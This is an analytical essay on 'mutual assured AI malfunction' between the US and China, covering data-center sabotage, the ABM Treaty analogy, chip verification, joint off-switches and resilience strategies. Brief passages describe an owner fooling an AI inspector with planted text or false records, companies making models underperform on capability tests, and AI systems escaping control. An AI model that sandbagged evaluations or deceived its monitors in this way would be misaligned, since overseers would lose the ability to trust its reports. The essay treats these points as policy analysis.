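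An exercise at RAND suggests how such beliefs might affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants advised the US government in a scenario where advanced AI had arrived. Those who thought the first country to get it would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give other officials a chance to object, which is useful if the alarm is false. Real officials might be more cautious than the participants, who did not have to bear the consequences of their advice.

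These beliefs do not seem to be widespread among leaders yet. Mazarr says that, according to most reports, Chinese officials do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Mueller adds that China might be content to copy American companies' breakthroughs, in which case attacking those companies would be counterproductive. But copying is attractive only if a follower can catch up, and the November 2026 forecasts of automated AI research within about a year could make Chinese officials less sure that China can.

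### What would remain if data centers were safe?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer most of these objections the way they answered Arnold's, by blaming the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, provides some support. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they used game theory to study such a race and concluded that it would increase the risk of conflict between great powers and of losing control of AI.

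Even if nobody could attack a data center, countries would still fear domination, and might well fear it more. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. It could attack chip factories, researchers or a rival's armed forces. A developer could also still lose control of its AI, and rivals would have fewer ways to stop it.

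Other dangers would disappear. A false alarm could no longer lead to needless sabotage of a data center. A developer whose training run failed would not wonder whether China had caused it, and Russia could not damage an American site and let China take the blame. Developers would also have less reason to rush. These dangers depend on the vulnerability that MAIM is meant to preserve. Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the motives for conflict, but they understate how much this vulnerability adds to the opportunities for it.

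They do propose ways to reduce the danger, such as using the milder rungs of the escalation ladder as a warning. But covert sabotage is a poor warning, because a developer who blames a software bug for a spoiled training run learns nothing about where the rival's red line is. A state that wants its sabotage to be understood has to reveal it, and can then no longer deny it.

Verification would help more directly. If inspections cut the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 10% to 1%, about 83% of alarms would be correct. A government would be less likely to attack by mistake, and its threats would be easier to believe when the danger was real.

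Governments have at least begun to talk about AI at the highest level. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. But agreeing on red lines and inspections would take much more than one visit, and until then each side would have to rely on its spies.

### When exposure deters and when it tempts

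Whether a data center's vulnerability deters its owner from racing or tempts a rival to attack depends heavily on how much the rival would lose by attacking. Mueller observes that making attacks likely to fail will not discourage a state that loses little by trying. In the earlier model, where the deterrence threshold was 0.9, suppose that a quiet cyberattack leads to an escalation loss of only 1 and, if it works, prevents a loss of 100. The rival will then launch it if its chance of success is above 1%, but below 90% the attack is too unreliable to stop the owner from racing.

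For a missile strike with an escalation cost of 80, that range is only from 80% to 90%. The rival does not attack below that range, and the owner holds back above it. An attack that would cause severe escalation and is almost certain to work therefore deters much better than one that would cause little escalation and might fail. It would also do far more damage if the two governments misjudged each other.

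Exposure also has to last, because a rival that thinks a data center may soon be safe is under pressure to act rather than take time to check its evidence. And the owner has to believe that the rival would be willing to attack. Mueller similarly argues that a state's vulnerability reassures its rivals only if they believe they could punish it severely enough. He doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry that vulnerable, because the industry is large, has duplicated equipment and involves many private companies.

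American data centers are currently the more tempting targets, because China's main options against them, hacking and hired saboteurs, are cheap, though unlikely to end a project. Chinese data centers are also within reach of American bombers and submarines. That could deter China from racing, but only if its leaders believed that an American president would bomb a nuclear power to stop an AI project.

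## Could states agree to leave their data centers unprotected?

A rival can safely delay an attack on a data center only while it expects the data center to stay exposed. Governments could create that expectation by agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues take as their model the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up almost all defense against each other's long-range nuclear missiles.

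### Why the superpowers gave up missile defense

In late 1966, the Soviet Union was building a missile defense around Moscow, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted one that would cover the whole country and give 25 cities extra protection. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara advised against defending cities from a Soviet attack. He reasoned that the Soviet Union, like the United States, wanted to be certain it could destroy its enemy in retaliation for a first strike, so it would respond to an American defense by building more missiles until Americans were as exposed as before. He was equally confident that American missiles could get through Soviet defenses, because the Pentagon had spent about $1.2 billion on devices to help them.

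Soviet leaders found this strange at first. McNamara made his case to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary of the talks, Kosygin was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. The two governments took almost five more years to reach a treaty.

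By then the United States and the Soviet Union had two reasons to limit missile defenses, as the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains. With limits in place, neither side would need extra missiles to overcome the other's defenses, and each would expect to be destroyed in return if it struck first.

### What the treaty allowed, and how each side checked it

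The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) banned defending a whole country. Each side could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States defended silos in North Dakota, but shut the system down within months of activating it in 1975 because it cost too much for the little protection it gave.

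The treaty also restricted large early-warning radars to the edges of each country, facing outward. A radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so the other country would learn early that a banned defense was being prepared.

Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other intelligence rather than inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or hide anything from it. A joint commission handled complaints.

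Under this arrangement, the Soviet Union took six years to admit publicly that one of its radars violated the treaty. An American satellite first detected the ten-story installation near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in July 1983, after several years of construction (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*). The American representative protested in the commission, but Moscow said the radar was for tracking spacecraft (The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*). A Soviet official conceded in an internal note of December 1986, published by the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted the treaty. The public admission came in 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze compared the station's size to that of the Egyptian pyramids (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

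American satellites had missed a huge building for years, and settling the dispute took six more. The treaty survived because one unfinished radar did not give the Soviet Union a working national defense. Under an agreement about AI, violations would have to be found and resolved much faster if a few months of automated research might decide the race.

### How the treaty ended

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty lapsed after the required six months' notice. In the White House's *President Discusses National Missile Defense* (2001), Bush said that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". The treaty had left the country vulnerable to missiles from Russia, which Bush no longer considered the main threat, and from anyone else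 who had them.

Russia reacted mildly to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The Arms Control Association reports that President Vladimir Putin assured Russians that their country had long been able to overcome missile defenses. Russia declared that it no longer felt bound by START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never taken effect (Acronym Institute, *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II*, 2002). But it stayed in the original START treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions*.

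Putin could be calm because a national missile defense would take many years to build and might never stop a Russian attack. A state that relied on hacking to stop a rival's AI project would have more reason to worry. The task force behind the SL5 security standard wants developers to be able to activate it within six months, so if an agreement on data centers had a similar notice period, it might expire just as the rival blocked the last way to hack in.

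### Where the comparison fails

The superpowers gave up missile defenses that neither expected to work against the other. Data center security works against many attackers, so states would lose much more by giving it up.

Data center security also has many more uses than missile defense. McNamara listed five purposes for a missile defense, including protection from a Chinese attack and from accidental launches, but all five involved shooting down missiles. The measures that protect an AI project from a foreign agency also protect bank records from thieves, equipment from vandals and trade secrets from competitors, so a government could not conclude from a new firewall that its rival was preparing to race.

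Even missile defenses were sometimes hard to classify. In 1966, American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether a second Soviet system was meant to shoot down bombers, missiles or both. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains that the treaty had no precise line between the long-range defenses it limited and the shorter-range ones it allowed. In 1997, American and Russian negotiators agreed to exempt interceptors slower than 3 kilometers per second, as long as neither side tested them against targets that were faster than 5 kilometers per second or had ranges above 3,500 kilometers. Under the agreement, which never took effect, each country would still have judged for itself whether its faster interceptors complied.

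A data center treaty modeled on the ABM Treaty could cover buildings much better than software, because outsiders can measure an interceptor's speed but can't use satellites to measure how hard a network is to hack.

| Rule in the ABM Treaty | Possible rule for data centers | Could a rival check it from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| No national missile defense | No missile defenses around frontier data centers | Mostly, but mobile launchers could arrive within days |
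| One defended area | A few protected sites for military computing | It could count the sites but not see the work inside |
| Early-warning radars only at the border | Large data centers only above ground and far from cities | Yes, for the largest sites |
| No deliberate concealment | No disguised data centers | Only partly, since small sites are easy to disguise |
| No equivalent | No computer security above an agreed level | No, except by trying to break in |

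The treaty also let each side protect its second-strike force. It did not restrict silos or submarines, and it allowed interceptors around silos. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967, McNamara counted 1,000 American missiles in underground silos and 656 launchers on submarines. A data center agreement, by contrast, would leave exposed what the two states were competing to build.

### The closing window

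Without an agreement, a state that starts to protect its data centers gives its rival a reason to attack before the work is finished. This is an example of a general puzzle about war. War is destructive, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains that rational governments can still fail to reach one because they may have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to bluff about it, or because they may be unable to commit to a deal that both would like. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both explanations to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem the greater danger.

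In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 100, and a fight would do 10 worth of damage to each. Each now has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. One of them is building a bunker that would raise its chance to 90%. Once the bunker is finished, that state could expect 90 − 10 = 80 from a fight, so it would accept no settlement below 80, leaving its rival at most 20. The rival therefore does better by fighting now, when it can expect 40.

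The owner would promise to leave its rival 45, since the remaining 55 is more than it expects from fighting today. But it would have an incentive to break that promise once the bunker was finished. The rival knows this, so they fight even though both would prefer the deal.

The danger depends on how much the balance shifts. If the bunker raised the owner's chance only to 60%, the owner would expect 50 from a later fight and could leave its rival as much as 50, so the rival would have no need to attack. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, preemptive attacks and disputes over strategic territory, where large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. Slightly better fences are therefore unlikely to start a war, but suddenly making an exposed project invulnerable might.

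Delaney describes a similar problem with American assurances to China. Once the United States had a decisive advantage, ordinary international pressure could no longer make it keep them. One partial solution would be to design American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without that safeguard. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit, and China would also have to believe that the safeguard worked.

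### Visible bunkers and invisible patches

A state might avoid this danger by never starting to build. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, modeled military investments that would cause a large, rapid shift in power. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the model predicts that the state will expect a preventive attack and not invest, so peace holds. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to finish it in secret, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

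Bunkers are closer to the visible case. A rival that threatened to attack one during construction, as the commenter beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested, would have years to deliver the threat, check its evidence and negotiate. Attacking an empty cavern would also kill fewer people than attacking a working site and would not interrupt anyone's services.

Striking an unprotected data center would still mean attacking a nuclear power, and the victim might hide its next AI project. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before the reactor started operating. Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret, and inspectors discovered the extent of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War.

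Computer security is much closer to the hidden case. Suppose a rival can stop secret hardening with an attack that is sure to work. Escalation from the attack would do the rival 40 units of harm, and letting the owner finish hardening would do it 100, so it attacks if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that hardening is under way. If its spies would find proof of real hardening 80% of the time, finding nothing is reassuring, and the rival attacks without proof only if it was at least 77% sure beforehand. If they would find proof only 20% of the time, an initial suspicion of about 45% is enough. If a quiet cyberattack also reduces the harm from escalation to 10, the initial suspicion needed falls to about 12%.

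Owners who pose no threat are therefore in danger when attacks are cheap and intelligence is poor. Both conditions apply to computer security, which is also the hardest kind of protection to restrict by treaty. An agreement would work best for bunkers, but they take so long to build and are so visible that governments could probably deal with them through threats alone.

### Does hardening reveal hostile intent?

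Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state which hardens its project, and ignores demands for transparency and milder acts of sabotage, gives others "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions". How much a rival can learn from hardening depends on how often harmless governments do the same. Suppose a rival initially sees a 10% chance that a government wants dominance, and thinks a government with this aim would harden its data centers 90% of the time. If only 10% of harmless governments would do so, seeing the construction should raise the rival's estimate to 50%. If 60% would, because they fear drones or thieves, the estimate should rise only to about 14%.

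A good argument for an agreement not to build bunkers is that harmless governments would mostly keep it, so a new bunker would be much stronger evidence of hostile intent. An agreement could also help with rumors of hardening, which Hendrycks and colleagues say could cause alarm even if hardening made little practical sense.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not rely on hardening alone as evidence that a state seeks dominance, and refusing all talks would be stronger evidence. But they want states to try milder sabotage first, and a government whose training runs keep failing will want better security whether or not it seeks dominance. Its rival could easily mistake this self-protection for proof that it does.

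### Can security stop terrorists but not states?

An agreement to stay vulnerable would also have to allow protection against everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that keeping out the most capable states could take years and drive away talent. They say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. They recommend more ordinary measures, such as multi-factor authentication, automatic screen locks, closed blinds during internal presentations and strict limits on who can access a model's weights.

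A physical defense built to withstand only small attacks can stop weak attackers but not strong ones. McNamara took this approach to missile defense in September 1967, when he warned that a heavy system would provoke a Soviet buildup but announced a lighter one aimed at China (U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967)). The Soviet Union had enough missiles to get through the lighter system. McNamara's earlier memorandum had estimated that a limited system might keep American deaths from a Chinese attack below two million if China had 75 missiles, and might prevent them entirely if it had 25 or fewer.

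Netting and guards at a data center can similarly stop a few people with explosives or small drones, but not a salvo of cruise missiles. The problem for MAIM is that they can also stop criminals whom a state might hire for covert sabotage, so the state would have to use missiles instead.

Computer security is a less reliable way to keep terrorists out while letting intelligence agencies in, since a patch stops both. According to the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A terrorist group that learned of such a flaw could use it too.

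A developer could instead protect the model's weights much better than the data center's cooling system. The main terrorist risk the paper describes is theft of the weights, which might help a group make biological weapons. Strict limits on access and outgoing data would make the weights harder to steal but leave the cooling system as easy to disable, so a rival state could still stop the project. A terrorist who reached the cooling controls could cause an expensive shutdown but could not take the model.

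Protecting the model while leaving the cooling system exposed comes closest to what MAIM needs, but it has drawbacks. A rival could no longer easily steal the model to keep up, and would probably see less of the research. It would also find it harder to corrupt a training run quietly, so it would have to rely on attacks that the victim would notice. Any extortionist or hostile smaller state could also attack the cooling system. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention "joint off-switches", which in principle only chosen governments could use, but a thief might steal the means of operating one.

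The end of the ABM Treaty suggests that such compromises may not last. American leaders abandoned the treaty when they decided that they needed protection from weaker enemies. A serious terrorist attack on an AI data center would create similar pressure to close every gap, including those left open for a rival superpower.

### Remote sites

Governments could more easily agree on where to build data centers. Delaney advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race to limit computer security and put data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure. He also suggests preparing war plans, so that leaders who suddenly want to halt a rival's project have better options, and making China more aware of the risks of racing. For people who prefer the race, he recommends hardening data centers, distributing training, credibly threatening severe retaliation, and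 trying to convince China that the United States does not plan to crush it. Convincing China would matter a great deal, since it might otherwise see the other measures as preparation for an attempt to crush it.

Building data centers in remote areas would save lives if an attack came, and satellites could confirm their locations. It would also make an attack easier to order. In the earlier model, a rival with an escalation cost of 40 attacked if its chance of success was above 0.4, while the owner held back only if that chance was above 0.9. If remote siting cuts the escalation cost to 20, the rival attacks above 0.2. The owner's threshold stays the same, so the range in which the owner races and the rival attacks grows from 0.4–0.9 to 0.2–0.9. Remote siting therefore does not clearly make attacks less likely, but it is still worthwhile if the lives it saves and the lower risk of a wider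 war outweigh the extra attacks.

### Protection policy since 2025

Governments are moving toward more protection. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for data centers for military and intelligence work that could resist the most capable state attackers. Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to avoid that level of security. The plan also proposed a center for sharing information about threats to AI. This fits better with the original MAIM proposal, since Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to share such intelligence with developers.

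Britain classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and American analysts have called for a similar designation for AI. Such a designation would commit a government to helping owners prevent disruption and recover from it, though it would not make the sites heavily fortified. The government would then find it hard to promise a rival that the same sites would stay easy to disable.

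The Iranian strikes in the Gulf gave owners another reason to want protection. A data center in Abu Dhabi needs air defenses against Iran whatever the United States and China agree to. Negotiators could exempt such sites, much as the ABM Treaty allowed defenses against shorter-range missiles. But a developer could then move its most important project to an exempt site.

Private ownership is a further obstacle. The ABM Treaty limited weapons that belonged to the two governments, whereas most American AI data centers belong to companies with customers, insurers and shareholders. To keep a promise to leave the data centers vulnerable, the American government would have to stop these companies from protecting them. Some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf permanently lost their data, and a company that lost data in this way after following government orders would probably demand compensation. China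 could give its companies similar orders more easily, but the United States would have trouble checking whether they had obeyed.

None of the American measures would soon make a frontier project safe from a determined superpower. Protection is slow and expensive, so data centers will probably stay vulnerable for some time even if no government agrees to leave them that way. States might still reach a narrow agreement to give notice of large underground construction, keep their biggest sites away from cities and not surround them with missile defenses. Each government would remain free to improve its computer security, and so to block cyberattacks, the least violent way of stopping a project.

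## What could stability rest on instead?

If governments keep protecting their data centers, a state that fears a rival's project will eventually need another way to stop it or a reason to tolerate it. The state could threaten something other than data centers, or accept inspections and controls if its rival does the same. It could also give up on stopping the project and make itself harder to cripple.

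### Chip factories and supply chains

A rival that cannot reach the chips in a data center might still stop new ones from arriving. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Hendrycks and Khoja say this supply chain is fragile enough that a powerful state could block supplies for months or years. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, so China could hit the main source of American chips with missiles too short-ranged to reach data centers in Texas. But an attack on Taiwan might bring the United States into a war.

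Abecassis asks in the MIRI essay why states use export controls, but not threats or sabotage, to stop AI progress. One reason may be that export controls are much safer. They kill nobody, and a government can lift them in return for concessions.

Cutting off supplies works slowly, however. Suppose a state's stock of AI chips doubles every year. One year after its supply stops, it will have half the computing power it expected, and after two years a quarter, but it will still have every chip it started with. The threat of a cutoff could discourage a long build-up, but not an intelligence recursion that a state could finish within months on chips it already owned. Attacking chip factories is therefore a poor substitute for attacking data centers. It is more useful in combination with those attacks, because a state that has lost both its chips and its chip factories cannot rebuild quickly.

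Attacking chip factories is deterrence by denial only if the AI project still needs more chips. If it already has enough, the attack won't stop it and is only a punishment, which falls on every country that buys phones, cars and servers, including the attacker's own.

### Threats to things other than AI

At the top of the MAIM escalation ladder, a state threatens targets unrelated to AI, such as a rival's power grid or naval bases. This threat works even if data centers are perfectly safe, but it relies on deterrence by punishment alone.

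Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment when the threat of denial is credible. Since he thinks sabotage would only delay a project, he expects MAIM to need threats of wider punishment. If data centers were secure, MAIM would have only those threats. In the earlier two-threshold example, the harm from punishment would have to exceed 90 to deter the racer from pursuing a prize worth 100, so threatening it would amount to threatening general war.

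The threat may also work only for a limited time. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a state with superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. That state would then no longer have to worry about being punished. Its rival would have to act before then, on uncertain intelligence, while the project continued behind its defenses.

### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would rather draw the red line at the production of advanced chips, or at the concentration of computing power in data centers, to prevent advanced AI development instead of interrupting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a related proposal in TIME in 2023, calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Abecassis points out that this assumes states can monitor some level of progress and stop it there, before anyone builds AI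 smarter than humans.

An early red line depends more on construction sites being vulnerable than on finished data centers being vulnerable. Satellites can reveal construction more than a year before a site opens, so a rival would have time to negotiate before attacking, as it would with a bunker under construction. This is still a strategy of denial, and it could work even if finished data centers were impregnable.

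A limit on the concentration of compute would do nothing about the data centers already running. The largest apparently has over a million H100-equivalents, so states would have to set the limit above that or agree to dismantle some of what they have. The limit would also encourage developers to link many smaller sites.

A threat against every large new data center is also hard to believe, because it would cover ordinary business in an industry where the threatening government's own companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of the benefits of AI, and he sees promise in combining threats with inducements, such as a guaranteed share of those benefits. A state would probably demand something like this in return for giving up its largest data centers.

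### Inspections

States could keep to an early limit much more easily if they agreed on it and let inspectors count their chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists what inspectors could check now or soon. They could measure how much computing power a site has, where that computing power is, and how much of it goes to training rather than running finished models. They could also check where the training data came from.

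Hendrycks and Khoja favor checking chips' locations remotely. A trusted server would send a message to a chip, which would sign a reply with a secret key, and the server would time the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. This method can show that nobody has moved a chip to another continent, but not which building it is in. The method also fails if somebody can copy the key from the chip.

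Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by asking the owner to record all of the work and then rerunning random pieces of it. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks will find at least one false record 95% of the time. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance of finding one. A chip can give slightly different results when it repeats a calculation, so inspectors need a way to tell these differences from cheating. The method also misses any chips that the owner never declared.

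For now, inspectors would have to visit in person, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Remote monitoring could be enough if manufacturers made new, more secure chips designed for it.

Nuclear inspectors have had a simpler task than AI inspectors would. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that AI has no comparable test, because methods for reading a model's inner workings do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

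Governments could probably begin counting and locating the chips in large data centers soon, but they could not yet reliably tell an intelligence recursion from ordinary work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) describes several approaches as workable and argues that research now would reduce their cost and the risk to national secrets. American policy proposals treat verification as something to prepare for later use. The think tank IFP wants the United States to "create option value" for cooperation on automated AI research. RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarized in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), includes building technology to verify potential agreements.

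Inspections also need enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect violations and stop them. A gentler form of enforcement is for a state that catches its rival cheating to resume its own project, which doesn't require anyone's data centers to be vulnerable. If inspectors find the violation within a month and the other side restarts within another, the cheater gains up to two months. That may be tolerable if AI improves at the pace of recent years, but it could be disastrous if two months of automated research produced superintelligence.

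### Inspectors that keep secrets

AI companies and armed forces would resist letting foreign inspectors read their code and records. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to help with the inspections, so that a state could show it was obeying the rules without revealing anything else. Both governments might agree on a model, test it, and run it on a sealed computer inside the data center. The model would check the code and the records of past work and output only a yes or no on whether it had found a violation, which would reveal very little about the project. Its memory would then be erased.

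The idea is plausible because models can already read far more code than a team of human inspectors could. But each government would have to trust a model that the other had helped to choose, and nobody has a sure way to show that a model has no hidden behavior. The owner might also mislead the model by planting text in the files or showing it a false copy of the records. And an answer of "yes" would be hard to act on if the accuser could not see the evidence. A government is unlikely to start a war over a program's finding if it would not do so over a report from its own spies.

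For now, an AI inspector would be more useful for helping human inspectors decide where to look. The human inspectors could then ask the owner to reveal a few specific files, and they would learn something even if the owner refused.

### Joint off-switches

An off-switch controlled by the rival would let it act on what inspections find. In one design, the chips stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted message from the rival. The owner could not forge the message, so the rival could halt the project by withholding it.

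The most detailed plan for using such switches is Plan A, the main proposal in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They publish all AI research and deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". They would begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips and locating all existing ones, as Astral Codex Ten explains. The chips would then go into data centers that both sides can audit.

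Each side's data centers would also be within easy reach of the other. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which the United States puts nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia and China puts its data centers in Canada. Each side's chips need messages from the other side to keep running. If either side breaks the deal, the other stops sending messages and destroys the violator's data centers.

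A joint off-switch is still a vulnerability, since it lets one state shut down another state's project, but the owner has agreed to it. The rival does not need to find a secret flaw or keep a spy in place, and both sides can test the switch in advance. If the rival only withholds messages, it can resume sending them once the two sides have settled their dispute. MAIM needs an attack that succeeds almost every time and causes little escalation, and neither hacking nor missile strikes can offer that.

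The switch would also let owners protect their data centers against everyone else. A developer could fix every known flaw and surround the site with guards, and the rival could still stop the data center. This would shut out terrorists but not a superpower, as long as nobody stole the means of sending or blocking the messages.

No one has shown that such a switch would hold against a determined government with physical possession of the chips. Forethought warns that a cheater might secretly disable it, which is why Plan A also relies on missiles. The cheater could also prepare to defend its data centers, or copy its weights and research elsewhere before the other side destroyed them.

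In Plan A, the world's computing power also grows a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought argues that the extra chips would make a breakdown of the deal far more dangerous. A government that spent several days discussing its response could be too late.

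China might also decide not to respond. Under MAD, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. The same fear would discourage China from using an off-switch, since it would know that if it destroyed American data centers, it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

China would probably lose more than the United States from mutual destruction. Under the plan, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Countries also keep some chips in storage that the other side does not threaten, and these follow the shares from before the deal, 80% for the United States and 8% for China. After mutual destruction, China's computing power would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth. The United States would therefore know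 that China has a strong reason to overlook an American violation.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide whether to bomb the data centers, without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but also the officials who might notice a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises another objection, that the plan covers monitoring and destruction in detail but has no real procedures for making decisions. The two governments would need to agree in advance on what counts as a violation and who decides that one has happened.

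Forethought leans toward a different agreement, in which states stop adding chips and improve AI slowly through better software. States would have less to destroy if the deal failed, and they could allow more chips later if that proved safer. But software leaks more easily than hardware, so secret projects would benefit from whatever the legal ones discovered.

### Pacing frontier AI

Some employees of AI companies have also asked governments, in an open letter, to slow or "pace" the development of frontier AI. Analysts who assessed the letter for Noahpinion found evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. They were less sure how much this automation would speed up AI progress or how severe the risks would be, but they thought some preparation was justified.

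A government could regulate the pace of AI development by law. It might, for example, block training runs it considered too risky, or make a company wait two or three months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. But an American law would not bind a Chinese developer. If China is six months behind, one such wait would use up a third to half of the American lead, and Americans would want some assurance that China was waiting too.

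Companies could also control the pace of AI development by promising one another not to go beyond a certain level of AI ability without adequate safeguards. They would need a test of ability that all of them trusted, and a company that did not want to slow down would have a reason to make its models do badly on the test.

Neither approach needs vulnerable data centers, because companies would obey their own government or keep a promise to each other. For the same reason, neither can replace MAIM between rival states. A Chinese official could not test an American company's best model without access to it, and the company might offer a weaker one. But regular evaluations and published limits would give foreign governments more information than they have now, and a mandatory wait would give them time to respond before a new model had built its successor.

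### Making AI systems survivable

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr instead assumes that states should stop trying to hold each other's AI projects at risk, and he proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would back its promise with greater openness and restraint in how it used new AI capabilities. The two could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

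Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same point about Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully. Mazarr therefore wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and to learn as much as it can about Chinese AI. The most important part of his strategy is resilience. The United States would hide, disperse, defend and harden its AI systems, and keep spare capacity so that it could recover from an attack. It would also strengthen computer security, power grids and disaster recovery across the country, and remain able to retaliate in many ways.

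A promise not to attack becomes more believable when an attack would not work anyway. The wider preparations would also be useful even if no state ever attacked. Mazarr expects the first serious incidents to involve terrorists or AI systems that escape control, and destroying a rival's data center would not prevent those. RAND has argued separately that resilience could become a strategic advantage as damaging AI incidents grow more common. After the Iranian strikes in the Gulf, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) called for governments to spread data centers out geographically and treat them as critical infrastructure.

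But two parts of Mazarr's strategy conflict if both countries adopt them. Each would try to learn everything about the other's AI while hiding its own. The country with better spies would feel safer, and the other would face a hidden, well-defended project it knew little about. Staying level is also hard when both countries attempt it, because a government that is unsure whether it is behind will usually try to get ahead. Dispersing and hardening data centers without hiding them could avoid part of this problem. The data centers would lose some protection, but a rival could at least see how many there were.

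### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller proposed a similar strategy, AGI Rideout, for RAND in April 2026. The name echoes nuclear planning, where to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it before responding, so that nobody has to launch missiles on an uncertain warning. They worry that states will race recklessly if they expect that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

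Under this approach, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. An attack would then neither stop its progress nor appeal to a rival. The United States would also develop ways to counter adversaries' military uses of AI and try to keep as many options open as possible.

The second task matters because it reduces what a rival could gain from having the best AI. If China found a new way to track submarines, for example, the United States might respond with decoys or quieter boats. A state that could counter such advances would have less to fear from falling behind in AI, and so less reason to sabotage the leader. In the two-threshold model, that state would lose less if the leader's project succeeded, so an attack would need a higher chance of success to be worthwhile, whereas hardening data centers lowers the chance that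 an attack succeeds.

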